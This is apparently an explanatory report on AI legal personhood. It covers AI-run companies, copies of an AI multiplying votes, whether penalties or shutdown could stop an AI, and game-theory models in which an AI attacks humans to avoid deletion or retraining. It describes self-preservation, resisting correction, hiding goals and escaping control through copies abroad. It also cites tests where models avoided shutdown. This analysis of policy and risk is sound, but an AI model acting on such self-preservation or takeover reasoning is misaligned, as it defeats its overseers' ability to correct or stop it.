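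In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, promised changes that would require automated companies to have responsible humans. C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reports that the changes had not appeared when the organisations wrote to her. Four months after the bill arrived, no debate date had been set, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). The government has meanwhile introduced some of its other company reforms by regulation. Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November, so the bill can be debated before the next one, in March, only if Milei's government puts it on the agenda of a special session.

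Neither proposal would create the kind of legal person that Harari and Yampolskiy fear, because both would keep a human or a human-controlled business in the structure. The Delaware draft would also let that person or business shut the company down. But both proposals would make AI management normal. If AI-run companies turned out to be profitable and safe for several years, their owners would have a good argument for removing human supervision as a needless expense.

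### Millions of persons with one interest

An AI's ability to copy itself makes some rights far more dangerous than others. Copying multiplies only the rights that the law gives equally to each person, such as a vote or a turn to speak at a public hearing. If an AI with $1 million divides it among a thousand copies of itself, each copy has $1,000 and the group is no richer.

Voting is the clearest example. If ten million people chose between two candidates by tossing coins, the winner's margin would be less than about 6,200 votes 95% of the time, so a bloc of 6,200 identical AI voters could nearly always decide the result. Real margins are usually wider. A candidate who led by five percentage points would be 500,000 votes ahead. But at LoPucki's price of $70 per company, creating 500,000 new legal persons would cost $35 million. If a country gave each of them a vote, whoever controlled them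 could erase that lead.

The problem doesn't depend on the AI's motives. Millions of sincere, well-informed copies would still vote almost identically, because they would have the same training and interests. The rule of one person, one vote works partly because nobody can quickly produce large numbers of adult citizens. Parents need 18 years to raise one voter, and that voter may well have different political views from theirs.

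Limits on donations would fail in the same way. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an American citizen could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election. If the law treated a million AI copies as citizens, together they could give one candidate $3.5 billion. American law forbids donating in someone else's name, but each copy would give its own money in its own name.

The flood of speech that Brakel fears does not require legal rights. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one student had submitted more than 7.7 million of them.

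Legal personhood would make a flood of comments from copies of an AI harder to stop. An official can delete fake comments because no real person wrote them. If every copy were a legal person with a right to speak, its comment would be genuine, and deleting it might be censorship. Brakel expects that AI systems would also sue to overturn modest safeguards, such as a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content, and might sometimes win.

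Lawmakers could avoid most of these problems by refusing to give AI the vote and by counting all copies of a model as one speaker or donor. The second rule would be harder to enforce, since a developer could make small changes to each copy and claim they were different systems. A high minimum capital requirement for AI-run companies would discourage mass copying. If each company had to hold $50,000, a million of them would need $50 billion. The Delaware draft already includes a minimum, which the secretary of state would set.

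### A lawful path from profit to influence

A company needs far less than 1% of the world's wealth to influence a government. Cryptocurrency companies provided most of the money for the super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates, which spent about $130 million on the 2024 American elections. Most of the candidates these groups backed won, though many would have won anyway. In 2025, Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted.

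Suppose a software-run company sells bookkeeping to 500,000 small businesses for $1,000 a year each and keeps 30% as profit. Its profit would be $150 million a year, enough to match Fairshake's spending, and it could earn that much or more without breaking any law.

| Stage | What the company does | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Its founder hands control to the software | The founder, before withdrawing; the company registry; the bank |
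| Growth | It charges less than human bookkeepers and reinvests its profit | Customers, competitors, competition authorities |
| Politics | It hires lobbyists and funds a super PAC | Lawmakers, by banning the spending; journalists, by exposing it |
| New laws | Lawmakers relax the rules on software-run companies | Voters, courts, a later legislature |
| Dependence | Tax offices and most small businesses rely on its software | The same people, but at a high cost |

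The early checks take little effort, but hardly anyone has a reason to use them. A bank clerk who opens an account for a small bookkeeping company doesn't expect it to endanger democracy. By the last stage, many people might want to stop the company, but closing it would leave half a million businesses without their financial records in the middle of the tax year.

Turning spending into new laws is the least certain part of the path. Money often fails in politics when voters are paying attention. In 2025, Elon Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on an election for Wisconsin's supreme court, but their candidate lost by about ten points. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no persuasive effect on how Americans voted in general elections.

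Lobbying works better on technical questions that few voters follow. The rules that matter most to a software-run company, such as whether its legal representative must be able to overrule the software, are of this kind. A company could get several of these rules changed without the changes ever deciding an election. Yampolskiy's path is therefore more plausible as a slow weakening of company law than as the purchase of a government.

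Many companies with human owners have followed the same path, but their owners eventually retire or change their minds, and voters can pressure them in person.

### Losing control without breaking the law

The path above involves a single company with a plan, but Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI sought power and nobody broke the law. They start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or an idea spreads only if people like it enough to repeat it.

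AI could remove the need for people's work one decision at a time. A company replaces its accountants because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets software draft its rules because the software is faster. Each choice is sensible, and anyone who refuses to make it falls behind. But people who no longer do the work lose the power to withhold it. Workers whom nobody needs achieve nothing by striking, and an army of machines will not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers might.

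When people lose influence in one area, their losses in others get worse. As AI-run businesses earn a larger share of income, they can spend more on lobbying. Workers now provide most of the American government's revenue, since income and payroll taxes make up about five-sixths of the federal total. A government that collected most of its money from AI companies would have more reason to please those companies and less reason to educate its citizens or keep them healthy. If AI systems also wrote most of the news, people might not notice the change or might come to see it as progress.

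In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to the "resource curse" of some oil states. Rulers who can live on oil money don't need to tax a productive population, and they often neglect or repress their people. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its people's work, at least if they are already strong.

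Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work, but rich democracies treat them well because they vote. If votes alone can protect people who produce nothing, people could let machines do the work and still govern themselves. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because votes also depend on people to count them and to obey and enforce the result. Pensioners have always lived among workers, soldiers and officials who shared their interests and expected to grow old themselves. There has never been a society in which hardly any humans did those jobs, so history can't settle the question.

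The argument weakens the case that legal personhood is the main danger, because nearly all of the process it describes could happen while AI systems remained property and human shareholders collected the profits. A law against AI personhood would not stop a company from replacing its staff with AI or a ministry from relying on it.

Personhood could still make the outcome worse. As long as humans own the AI companies, some people have a legal claim to the wealth, and governments can tax those people or pass their shares to everyone else. If AI systems owned themselves, even the shareholders would lose their claim. Kulveit and colleagues therefore list limits on AI ownership of assets as a possible remedy, along with higher taxes on income from AI and human oversight of important decisions.

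## Whether the law could punish or stop an AI that is a legal person

According to premise 5 of the existential-threat objection, the penalties that restrain companies would not restrain an AI. Harari and Milei argued about this in June 2026.

### Prison, bankruptcy and the AI executive

In his column of 8 June, which La Nación quotes at length, Harari argues that a human chief executive fears the company's bankruptcy but, as a human being, fears ten years in prison even more. An AI in the job would have the corporate role without being human, so the threat of prison would mean nothing to it, and Harari thinks it is unclear what else could control it.

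Milei replied on 18 June in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He promised that AI-run companies that broke the law would face the same penalties as human-run ones. If AI-run companies are riskier, he argued, that is a reason to make them legal persons, because their victims could then claim against identifiable assets. He also saw a contradiction in Harari's saying both that nobody can punish an AI and that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for it amounts to death. By that reasoning, Milei argued, an AI would have more at stake than a human executive ("death rather than prison") and should be more careful to obey the law.

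The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* attributes a fuller argument to Milei, which does not appear in the official English text. In that version, he argues that companies cannot go to jail either, but courts punish them with fines, loss of assets and dissolution. These penalties would also deter an AI if it "values its own survival, continuity, or resources".

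Harari and Milei could each be right about different companies. Suppose an AI-run company can make $10 million from a fraud, and regulators catch one such fraud in ten. If the company expects $200 million in future profits, a one-in-ten chance of dissolution costs it $20 million on average, so the fraud isn't worth the risk. If it has poor prospects and owns only $20 million, it can lose at most $30 million, including the proceeds of the fraud. Its average loss is then at most $3 million, which is less than the $10 million it stands to gain.

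A company on the edge of bankruptcy has even less to lose. If it owes $12 million and owns $10 million, it has little reason not to stake everything on a crime with a small chance of a huge profit, because its creditors bear the loss if the crime fails. Many American savings banks gambled this way in the 1980s under human managers, some of whom went to prison. Prison matters most in these cases because a person with no money can still lose their freedom.

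Milei also recalls an Isaac Asimov story about a scrupulously honest politician who may be a robot. But Asimov's robots behave well because their makers have built in laws against harming people. Asimov assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of giving AI safe aims.

### How penalties work on a company

Milei points out that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the fraud at Enron, the American energy firm that collapsed in 2001. That is true, but Enron was bankrupt, and the government prosecuted its executives rather than relying on fines. Jeffrey Skilling, its former chief executive, spent about 12 years in prison. Congress also made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for those who wilfully certify false ones.

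*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a company's legal responsibility remains tied to identifiable humans. Even a fine works partly through them. Shareholders lose money and complain to the board, the board dismisses a manager, and the next manager is more careful. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis defends corporate liability by arguing that a company is in the best position to discipline and correct its employees, and likewise its algorithms. This is a good reason to hold a company responsible for software that it can retrain or replace, but a much weaker one when the software runs the company and nobody else has the authority to correct it.

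Harari's argument makes prison sound more effective than it is. The makers of the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty to federal crimes in 2007 and again in 2020, but none of their executives went to prison. An AI should be compared with executives who know they will probably stay free.

Fines can deter an AI only if it has lasting goals that money serves. An AI that wants to run a shipping business for decades will need money next year, so it has a reason to avoid a fine, but a copy that exists for ten minutes to complete one task has no such reason. Bankruptcy ends a company but may not end the AI running it, because the AI's weights could survive on another computer and the AI could run a different company the next day.

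In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which is meant to respond to penalties. The A-corp would own the computing power and other resources that the AIs need for their goals, so a fine would directly reduce what they could do. The AIs in charge would also have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might spend the resources on something else. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect each A-corp to settle over time into a lasting unit with coherent aims, which would respond rationally to the threat of liability.

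This theory of how AIs would behave has not yet been tested on a real company. An A-corp's aims could also be coherent without being good. A well-organised A-corp would avoid an offence if the fine were larger than the gain, but if the fine were smaller, it would commit the offence and pay the fine as a business expense. Yampolskiy expects very rich AI companies to treat fines this way.

### LoPucki's case that nobody could deter an algorithmic entity

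Bayern saw little danger in companies without human members. He argued that software with the help of one willing human can already do nearly everything such a company could. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) replies that the human is a safeguard. The police can threaten a company's human controller with prison, and friends, relatives and colleagues can put pressure on a controller who plans something legal but abhorrent. If the company planned a bombing, a human controller would risk their life, while software would risk only the money it spent.

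LoPucki thinks an algorithmic entity would care about its survival only as a means to another goal. He cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's example of an AI built to maximise the production of widgets, which might do best by ordering a factory and then destroying itself. A threat to dissolve the entity would not stop that plan. LoPucki concludes that a government might persuade an AI to use different methods but could never deter it from its goal.

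The distinction between goals and methods is important, but criminal law mostly tries to deter harmful methods. A government doesn't need to stop a company from wanting money if it can stop the company from getting it by fraud. LoPucki's point is most worrying when the goal itself is harmful, as with an AI built to commit terrorism.

Copying makes punishment even harder, since an order against one company doesn't affect copies abroad. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. If an AI had a copy in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%, and with a hundred jurisdictions it would be almost certain. But governments influence each other, and a treaty could make most of them act together.

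A human who owned ten companies could do the same, but LoPucki notes that a court might then treat the companies as one, because the same person controlled them all. He doesn't explain why a court could not do this when the same algorithm controlled them all. Treating commonly controlled companies as one would also help against Yampolskiy's disposable companies. The threat of dissolution would not deter a company that plans to close after one crime, but a court could still seize its parent's assets.

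The court would first have to discover the connection. A team led by the political scientist J. C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies, in 181 countries. LoPucki reports that almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. In an earlier experiment, Sharman set up a Nevada company without his name on its founding documents and opened an account for it at one of America's five largest banks, using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

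LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill to make American companies reveal their real owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which restored most of the secrecy he had complained about.

### Stopping an AI that penalties don't deter

Deterrence depends on what an AI wants, but some measures would work whatever it wanted, just as a locked door stops a burglar who isn't afraid of prison. LoPucki writes that a program could extort a ransom in Bitcoin without being a legal person, but it would need a company to use the money to open a bank account, lease a building or deal with legitimate businesses. Any AI that relies on banks, landlords and suppliers is therefore vulnerable to a government order that forbids them to serve it.

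| Measure | What the AI would lose | How it might get round the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing its bank accounts | The ability to pay staff and suppliers | Digital currencies, or a human who pays for it |
| Withdrawing a licence | Regulated business, such as insurance or lending | Moving into an unregulated trade |
| Dissolving its company | Property and contracts in that company's name | Another company, perhaps abroad |
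| Cutting off its computing power | The ability to run at all | Copies on other computers |

The loss of a licence can destroy even a large company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into Enron. Andersen gave up its licences to audit public companies and collapsed within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

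Governments have less experience with software that has no controller, but Tornado Cash, a program that hides where digital currency came from, is a useful precedent. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with it. Its use then fell sharply but never stopped. Nobody could switch it off, because it ran on a blockchain and its makers had given up the power to change it.

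In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning a program that nobody can own or control. The law let the Treasury block property, the court held, and such a program is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

The Tornado Cash case partly supports Milei, because the Treasury would have had a clear target if Tornado Cash had been a company with its own assets. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), published by Google DeepMind, similarly argues that a limited legal status could create an "individual" for the law to sanction. But the case also supports LoPucki, since the program kept running on thousands of computers during the legal dispute.

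An advanced AI would be easier to find than Tornado Cash, because it needs far more computing power. The most capable models run on expensive chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity and belong to a small number of companies. A government could order those companies to stop running a particular AI. The order would be less effective if the AI could do its work with a smaller model on ordinary computers, or if another country let it use a data centre there. Control over chips is therefore a strong safeguard against a single AI-run business, but a weaker one against many copies of an AI that a government supports.

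### Many companies and one faulty model

An AI might also do great harm without intending to break any law. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too little money to pay for the damage it causes, and *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that an AI person might own nothing beyond what its creators gave it. In an economic analysis of this problem, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks when limited liability for AI entities would still leave somebody with enough reason to prevent accidents (abstract in Solum, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

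The first difficulty is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a business has 1,000 delivery robots and $10 million. If the business is a single company and a robot causes a $500,000 injury, the victim can collect the full amount. If the owner turns every robot into a separate company with $10,000, the victim gets 2%. Even with ten robots in each company, the victim gets only 20%. Zucca concludes that requiring a minimum amount of capital per company becomes ineffective when owners can divide their business so cheaply. The minimum might still make it expensive to create a million AI donors, but it would not ensure that victims get paid.

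The second difficulty is that many entities may run on the same model. Suppose 10,000 AI companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing $1 million of damage. If their accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 130, so it could cover them all with $150 million. If the companies instead all use one model, with a 1% chance per year of a fault that makes every company cause that damage, the average cost is the same. But when the fault occurs, it causes $10 billion of damage at once, and the insurer's $150 million would cover only 1.5% of it.

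No individual company can do much to prevent such a fault. The developer could, but Zucca finds that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares this to a securitisation, in which a bank makes many loans and sells investors the right to repayment. The bank may then stop caring whether borrowers can repay, so regulators require it to keep at least 5% of the risk. Here the developer is in the bank's position and the victims are in the investors'. The companies' own capital covers the first losses and the victims bear the rest. But investors choose what to buy and can demand a lower price for a bad loan, whereas a pedestrian can't negotiate with a robot's developer in advance.

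Zucca calculates that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model could not pay. In the example, companies with $10,000 each could pay $100 million between them, and the developer would owe almost $9.9 billion. A 5% share of the unpaid loss would be only $495 million. If outsiders couldn't check how much safety work the developer did, it would have to bear all the harm its model's defects caused.

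Insurance rules might not help either. A common standard requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving a year. If the shared fault had a 0.4% chance of occurring each year, it would be too rare to affect that amount. A developer that reduced the chance to 0.1% would prevent an average of $30 million of damage a year, but the capital requirement would not fall for anyone.

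Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still work under three conditions. Courts would add together the liabilities of entities under common control, developers would pay for defects in their models and hold capital for that purpose, and regulators would judge capital rules partly by the incentives they create. These conditions would put the pressure back on human-run companies, which are more likely to respond to penalties.

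These remedies are designed for accidents and would do less about a takeover. No developer could pay for a permanent loss of control, and no court would be able to collect the money. A shared defect also matters for the existential threat. If a model had dangerous aims that its developer had missed, every AI person running on it would have those aims, and they might act on them at the same time.

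### Whether rights would get in the way of the off switch

If penalties fail, people need to be able to switch the AI off, and legal rights might make that unlawful. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that giving AI rights would be a huge mistake because people might no longer be allowed to shut it down. He compared it to giving citizenship to hostile extraterrestrials. Several research groups have found in tests that some AI models act to avoid being switched off. Jacy Reese Anthis, co-founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies digital minds, replied to Bengio that people could not live safely with such minds by controlling and coercing them. Anthis opposed both giving rights to every AI and denying them to all.

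Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web (2026). People can switch off a laptop without a judge's permission. How much harder it would be to switch off an AI that had rights depends on which rights it had.

Property rights would be a fairly weak obstacle to stopping a dangerous AI. In 1908 the US Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the city had made a mistake. In 1928 it let Virginia cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease dangerous to nearby apple orchards, without paying the owners. A government could use similar powers against such an AI even if it owned its own chips and weights.

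A recall could be harder if an AI owned itself. When a car has a dangerous fault, American law makes the manufacturer offer a free repair, but it generally doesn't make the car's owner accept it, and many owners never do. Under the same rule, the AI could refuse a repair, so legislators would need to make repairs compulsory for AI, as some countries already do for cars with serious faults.

Alexander and colleagues draw a more fundamental distinction between fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, and natural persons, which it merely recognises. A state that creates a company can also dissolve it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, therefore think that an AI with the status of a company poses no special problem, because the state's power to dissolve it already serves as an off switch.

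Alexander and Simon are right that a company has no right to life, and a legislature that gave AI only a company's rights could keep the power to shut it down. But dissolving a company ends its legal existence without stopping a computer program, so somebody would still have to take control of the weights and the machines. In England, property left in a dissolved company passes to the Crown, so the government could end up owning the AI.

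The difficult case is an AI that the law recognises as a natural person. Alexander and Simon assume that it would have a fundamental right to continued existence, much like a human's right to life. They distinguish an off switch, which suspends the AI but preserves its weights and current state so that it can later resume where it stopped, from a kill switch, which destroys it. In their view, suspension would restrict the AI's liberty but not its right to exist, and governments already restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric care. A pause would arguably be milder than any of these, because a detained person loses part of their life while a suspended AI does not experience the wait.

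Humans would also keep their right to protection from the AI, and courts would weigh it against the AI's rights. Alexander and Simon propose requiring an off switch and regular or continuous safety reviews for every AI person. One possible reviewer is Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would be highly intelligent but have few goals of its own and few ways to act on the world.

This is a good answer to the claim that giving an AI any rights would prevent a shutdown, but it depends on the pause being temporary. If the reviewers never found the AI safe, it might stay off forever, which would be hard to distinguish from deletion. A court might then demand stronger evidence of danger each year, as courts do when a hospital wants to keep detaining a patient. The government would have to prove that a system nobody had run for years was still dangerous.

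Retraining raises a harder problem than pausing. Developers normally correct a faulty model by changing its weights, but the right that Alexander and Simon describe includes keeping a persistent state and a single identity with "integrity and autonomy". Changing an AI's aims without its consent could violate both. The closest human comparison is compulsory medical treatment. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed prisons to give antipsychotic drugs to a dangerous prisoner against his will, but only if the treatment was in his medical interest. A correction that made an AI safer for people might not be in the AI's interest. Lawmakers who recognised such AIs as legal persons would have to decide in advance whether safety alone could justify changing them.

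Alexander and Simon would limit this problem by recognising only AIs that had a robust tendency to act morally and could keep promises. They think systems that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so legal rights would not prevent people from switching them off. This safeguard depends on an accurate test, because an AI that passed by deception, or changed afterwards, would have the strongest legal protection just when people needed to correct it.

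The difference between pausing an AI and deleting it would matter even more in extradition cases. European countries generally refuse to extradite a suspect who might face execution in the United States unless American officials promise not to seek the death penalty. If Europe recognised AIs as natural persons, its courts might refuse to hand over an AI that the United States intended to delete. They would have much less reason to refuse if American officials promised only to switch it off and store it.

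## The reply that rights would make AI less dangerous

Critics fear legal rights partly because rights could make an AI harder to switch off. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the off switch is itself a source of danger, because an AI that people can delete or retrain at any moment has a strong reason to attack them first. Salib and Goldstein would give AI the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who wrongfully harms it, all of which companies already have.

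The argument applies to AI systems that have some aims people don't share, can foresee what people will do, and are moderately powerful. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of defeating people but would run a real risk by trying. People can control a weaker AI without giving it rights, and a much stronger one could win so easily that rights would not restrain it. The argument does not depend on whether an AI can suffer or deserves anything.

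### Why each side would attack first

A developer owns its AI and will often want to replace it. As Salib and Goldstein point out, an AI that shares 40% of its developer's goals is worth much less to the developer than a replacement that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the developer's side. An AI that foresaw this might therefore treat all of humanity as its opponent. The developer would benefit from replacing the AI, but everybody would share the risk.

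They model this as a two-player game in which humans and AI can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently removing people's power to interfere. In each cell of the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
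| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000.

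Only the order of the numbers matters, and it reflects four assumptions: the winner gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking first is better than waiting to be attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

The most doubtful number in the model is the AI's payoff of zero when people switch it off. An AI that shares most of its owner's goals could expect its replacement to achieve much of what it wants, so it would have less reason to fight. In the article's 2024 draft, Salib and Goldstein nevertheless call conflict with a moderately powerful AI "practically assured" unless it has rights. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance that a loss of control would cause human extinction, or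 something similarly bad, at about 19% on average. The two claims don't contradict each other, because the survey also covered futures in which no such AI appears. But the model leaves out much of what could prevent a war, including better training.

### Why a right to survive would not be enough

The obvious remedy is to promise the AI that people won't delete it or change its goals without its consent, but its owner could still make it work full time on human projects. Salib and Goldstein model this situation by replacing the humans' option to attack with exploitation, and the AI's peaceful option with obedience.

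| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI now obeys because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by fighting. But people's safety then depends on continuing to exploit it. If they treated it more kindly and left it alone, it would do better by attacking them.

The peace also depends on the size of the payoffs. Compared with the first game, the promise moves 1,500 from humans to the AI. Humans must give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, but they must keep more than 3,000 for exploitation to be worthwhile. Both are possible only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, the original danger remains, but no promise of this kind produces a stable peace.

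The AI might not believe the promise. People give something up whenever they treat the AI better, so they always have a reason to break their word. That reason gets stronger if they expect the AI to become more powerful, since attacking now would be safer than facing a stronger opponent later. The draft compares this to the "Thucydides trap", named after the historian who thought Sparta went to war because it feared the rise of Athens.

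### How trade changes the payoffs

Contracts can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. But if the buyer can take the goods without paying, the seller will refuse to deliver, and both will miss out. A court that enforces contracts removes the seller's risk of not being paid.

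Humans and AI could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. But a court could enforce a small bargain, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time that the AI may use as it likes. Each bargain would give both sides a reason to preserve the peace and make the next one.

In the draft, Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it would have gained from a successful surprise attack. This calculation makes peace look easier to achieve than it is, for two reasons.

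First, the attacker's total in the model is 5,000 no matter how late it attacks, as though it had to give back everything it had already earned. A real AI could trade 1,667 times, keep the proceeds and then attack, so only the prospect of future trades can deter it.

Second, the model assumes that the AI values a distant trade as much as one today. The draft says that dropping this assumption would just mean more trades were needed, but that is true only if the AI is very patient. If each trade is worth 0.06% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with one trade a year, it could discount the future by no more than about 0.06% a year.

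Trade also leaves the fear of a surprise attack in place. If the AI expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking too. Let *V* be the value of all future trade to the AI, and *p* the chance that people will keep the peace. Trading is better for the AI when

p × V > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Large and growing trade makes peace much less fragile. If future trade is worth 5,001, the AI must be 99.9% sure of people's intentions. At 6,000 it needs to be only 50% sure, and at 10,000 only about 17%.

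This is one reason the draft recommends granting rights early, before AI is dangerous. People would be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise made under threat. But the draft compares today's systems to children, whose contracts courts generally don't enforce because children would agree to foolish bargains. It suggests waiting until AIs can benefit from using the rights.

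Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. The draft cites research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Studies of countries generally find that those with close economic ties fight less.

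But trade does not always prevent war, and it is least reassuring when one side is confident of winning. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and the Dutch East India Company had traded in Jayakarta for years before it burned the town.

### A worked example

The draft's simple model of war shows how much this confidence matters. In it, everything humans and an AI could fight over is worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, war is worth 40 to each.

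Now suppose that the AI legally owns 10 of the 100 and also gains 3 a year from trade with people. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, an endless income of 3 is worth 60 to it today (3 ÷ 0.05), so peace is worth 70 in total. If trade brings in only 1 a year, peace is worth 30. An AI that has no rights and expects to be deleted gets nothing from peace.

| AI's chance of winning | Value of attacking | No rights (peace worth 0) | Rights, little trade (30) | Rights, much trade (70) |
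|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | Attacks | Keeps the peace | Keeps the peace |
| 25% | 20 | Attacks | Keeps the peace | Keeps the peace |
| 50% | 40 | Attacks | Attacks | Keeps the peace |
| 80% | 64 | Attacks | Attacks | Keeps the peace |
| 95% | 76 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

The AI without rights attacks even when it will almost certainly lose, because it expects to lose everything anyway. The AI with a good income attacks only once its chance of winning passes 87.5%. With little trade, that threshold falls to 37.5%.

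The destructiveness of war matters as much as the odds. If the AI could win without destroying anything, a 70% chance of winning would make an attack worthwhile. If a war destroyed 40 instead of 20, even certain victory would bring only 60, and the AI would never attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They think this would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, who use ordinary chips for most of their computing. But the system would deter an AI only if the AI couldn't disable it first, and a false alarm would be very expensive.

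### Other arguments for giving an AI something to lose

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, applies the same reasoning to deception. An AI that expects people to retrain it if they discover its real goals has a reason to hide them. If it could legally pursue those goals, it could admit to them and bargain openly. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could earn money and buy some. If it stole them instead, it would risk losing its freedom and being switched off, which would stop it from making paperclips.

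The essay recommends keeping some controls on AI as well as granting rights, so its case is more modest than its title suggests. Other advocates add that power would be spread more widely if AIs were independent than if a few companies owned all the best systems. This would help against a company that wanted to dominate everyone else, unless the independent AIs all ran on that company's model.

In a follow-up, Salib and Goldstein extend their case from safety to human flourishing, arguing that AIs with economic rights would contribute more to growth than AIs that companies own. A worker who keeps part of the proceeds has a reason to look for more valuable work, which an owner may not know about. The argument is strong for people, but a developer can train an AI to look for valuable work without paying it. Faster growth would not necessarily make people safer either, since the AIs would get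 richer too.

Salib and Goldstein accept much of the existential-threat objection. They agree with premise 4, that some AI systems would act against human interests, and they expect AI to match or surpass people at most work, which is close to premise 1. They also accept part of premise 3, that rights could make an AI richer and more powerful. But they deny that rights would make AI more dangerous on balance, because an AI without rights would have so little to lose.

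They reject premise 5, that penalties would not restrain an AI, because an AI with rights would have money and future trade to lose. Premise 2, immortality, even supports their case, because an AI that expects to exist for centuries has more reason to value future trade than one that expects to stop existing next year. In the example, doubling the discount rate to 10% would reduce the value of peace from 70 to 40, and the AI would attack once its chance of winning passed 50%.

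### Whether people would have anything to offer

Trade can protect people only while an AI wants something from them. It might want their land, chips or electricity, but once it had bought these, they would have only their work left to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI at some jobs for a while, perhaps because robots are clumsy or training data is scarce. They expect AI to become better at everything eventually, and their argument about trade after that point relies on comparative advantage.

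Their example is a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, even though Betty is slower, because doing so saves her $200. The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid jobs in this way even if AI surpassed them at every task.

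Alice hires Betty because there is only one Alice. An AI could copy itself, so its time wouldn't be scarce, but the chips it runs on might be. Suppose that repairing a server would take an AI one hour of chip time, which it could otherwise use for work worth $50. It would then pay a person up to $50 for the repair. The most it would pay is

chip time the job needs × value of that chip time

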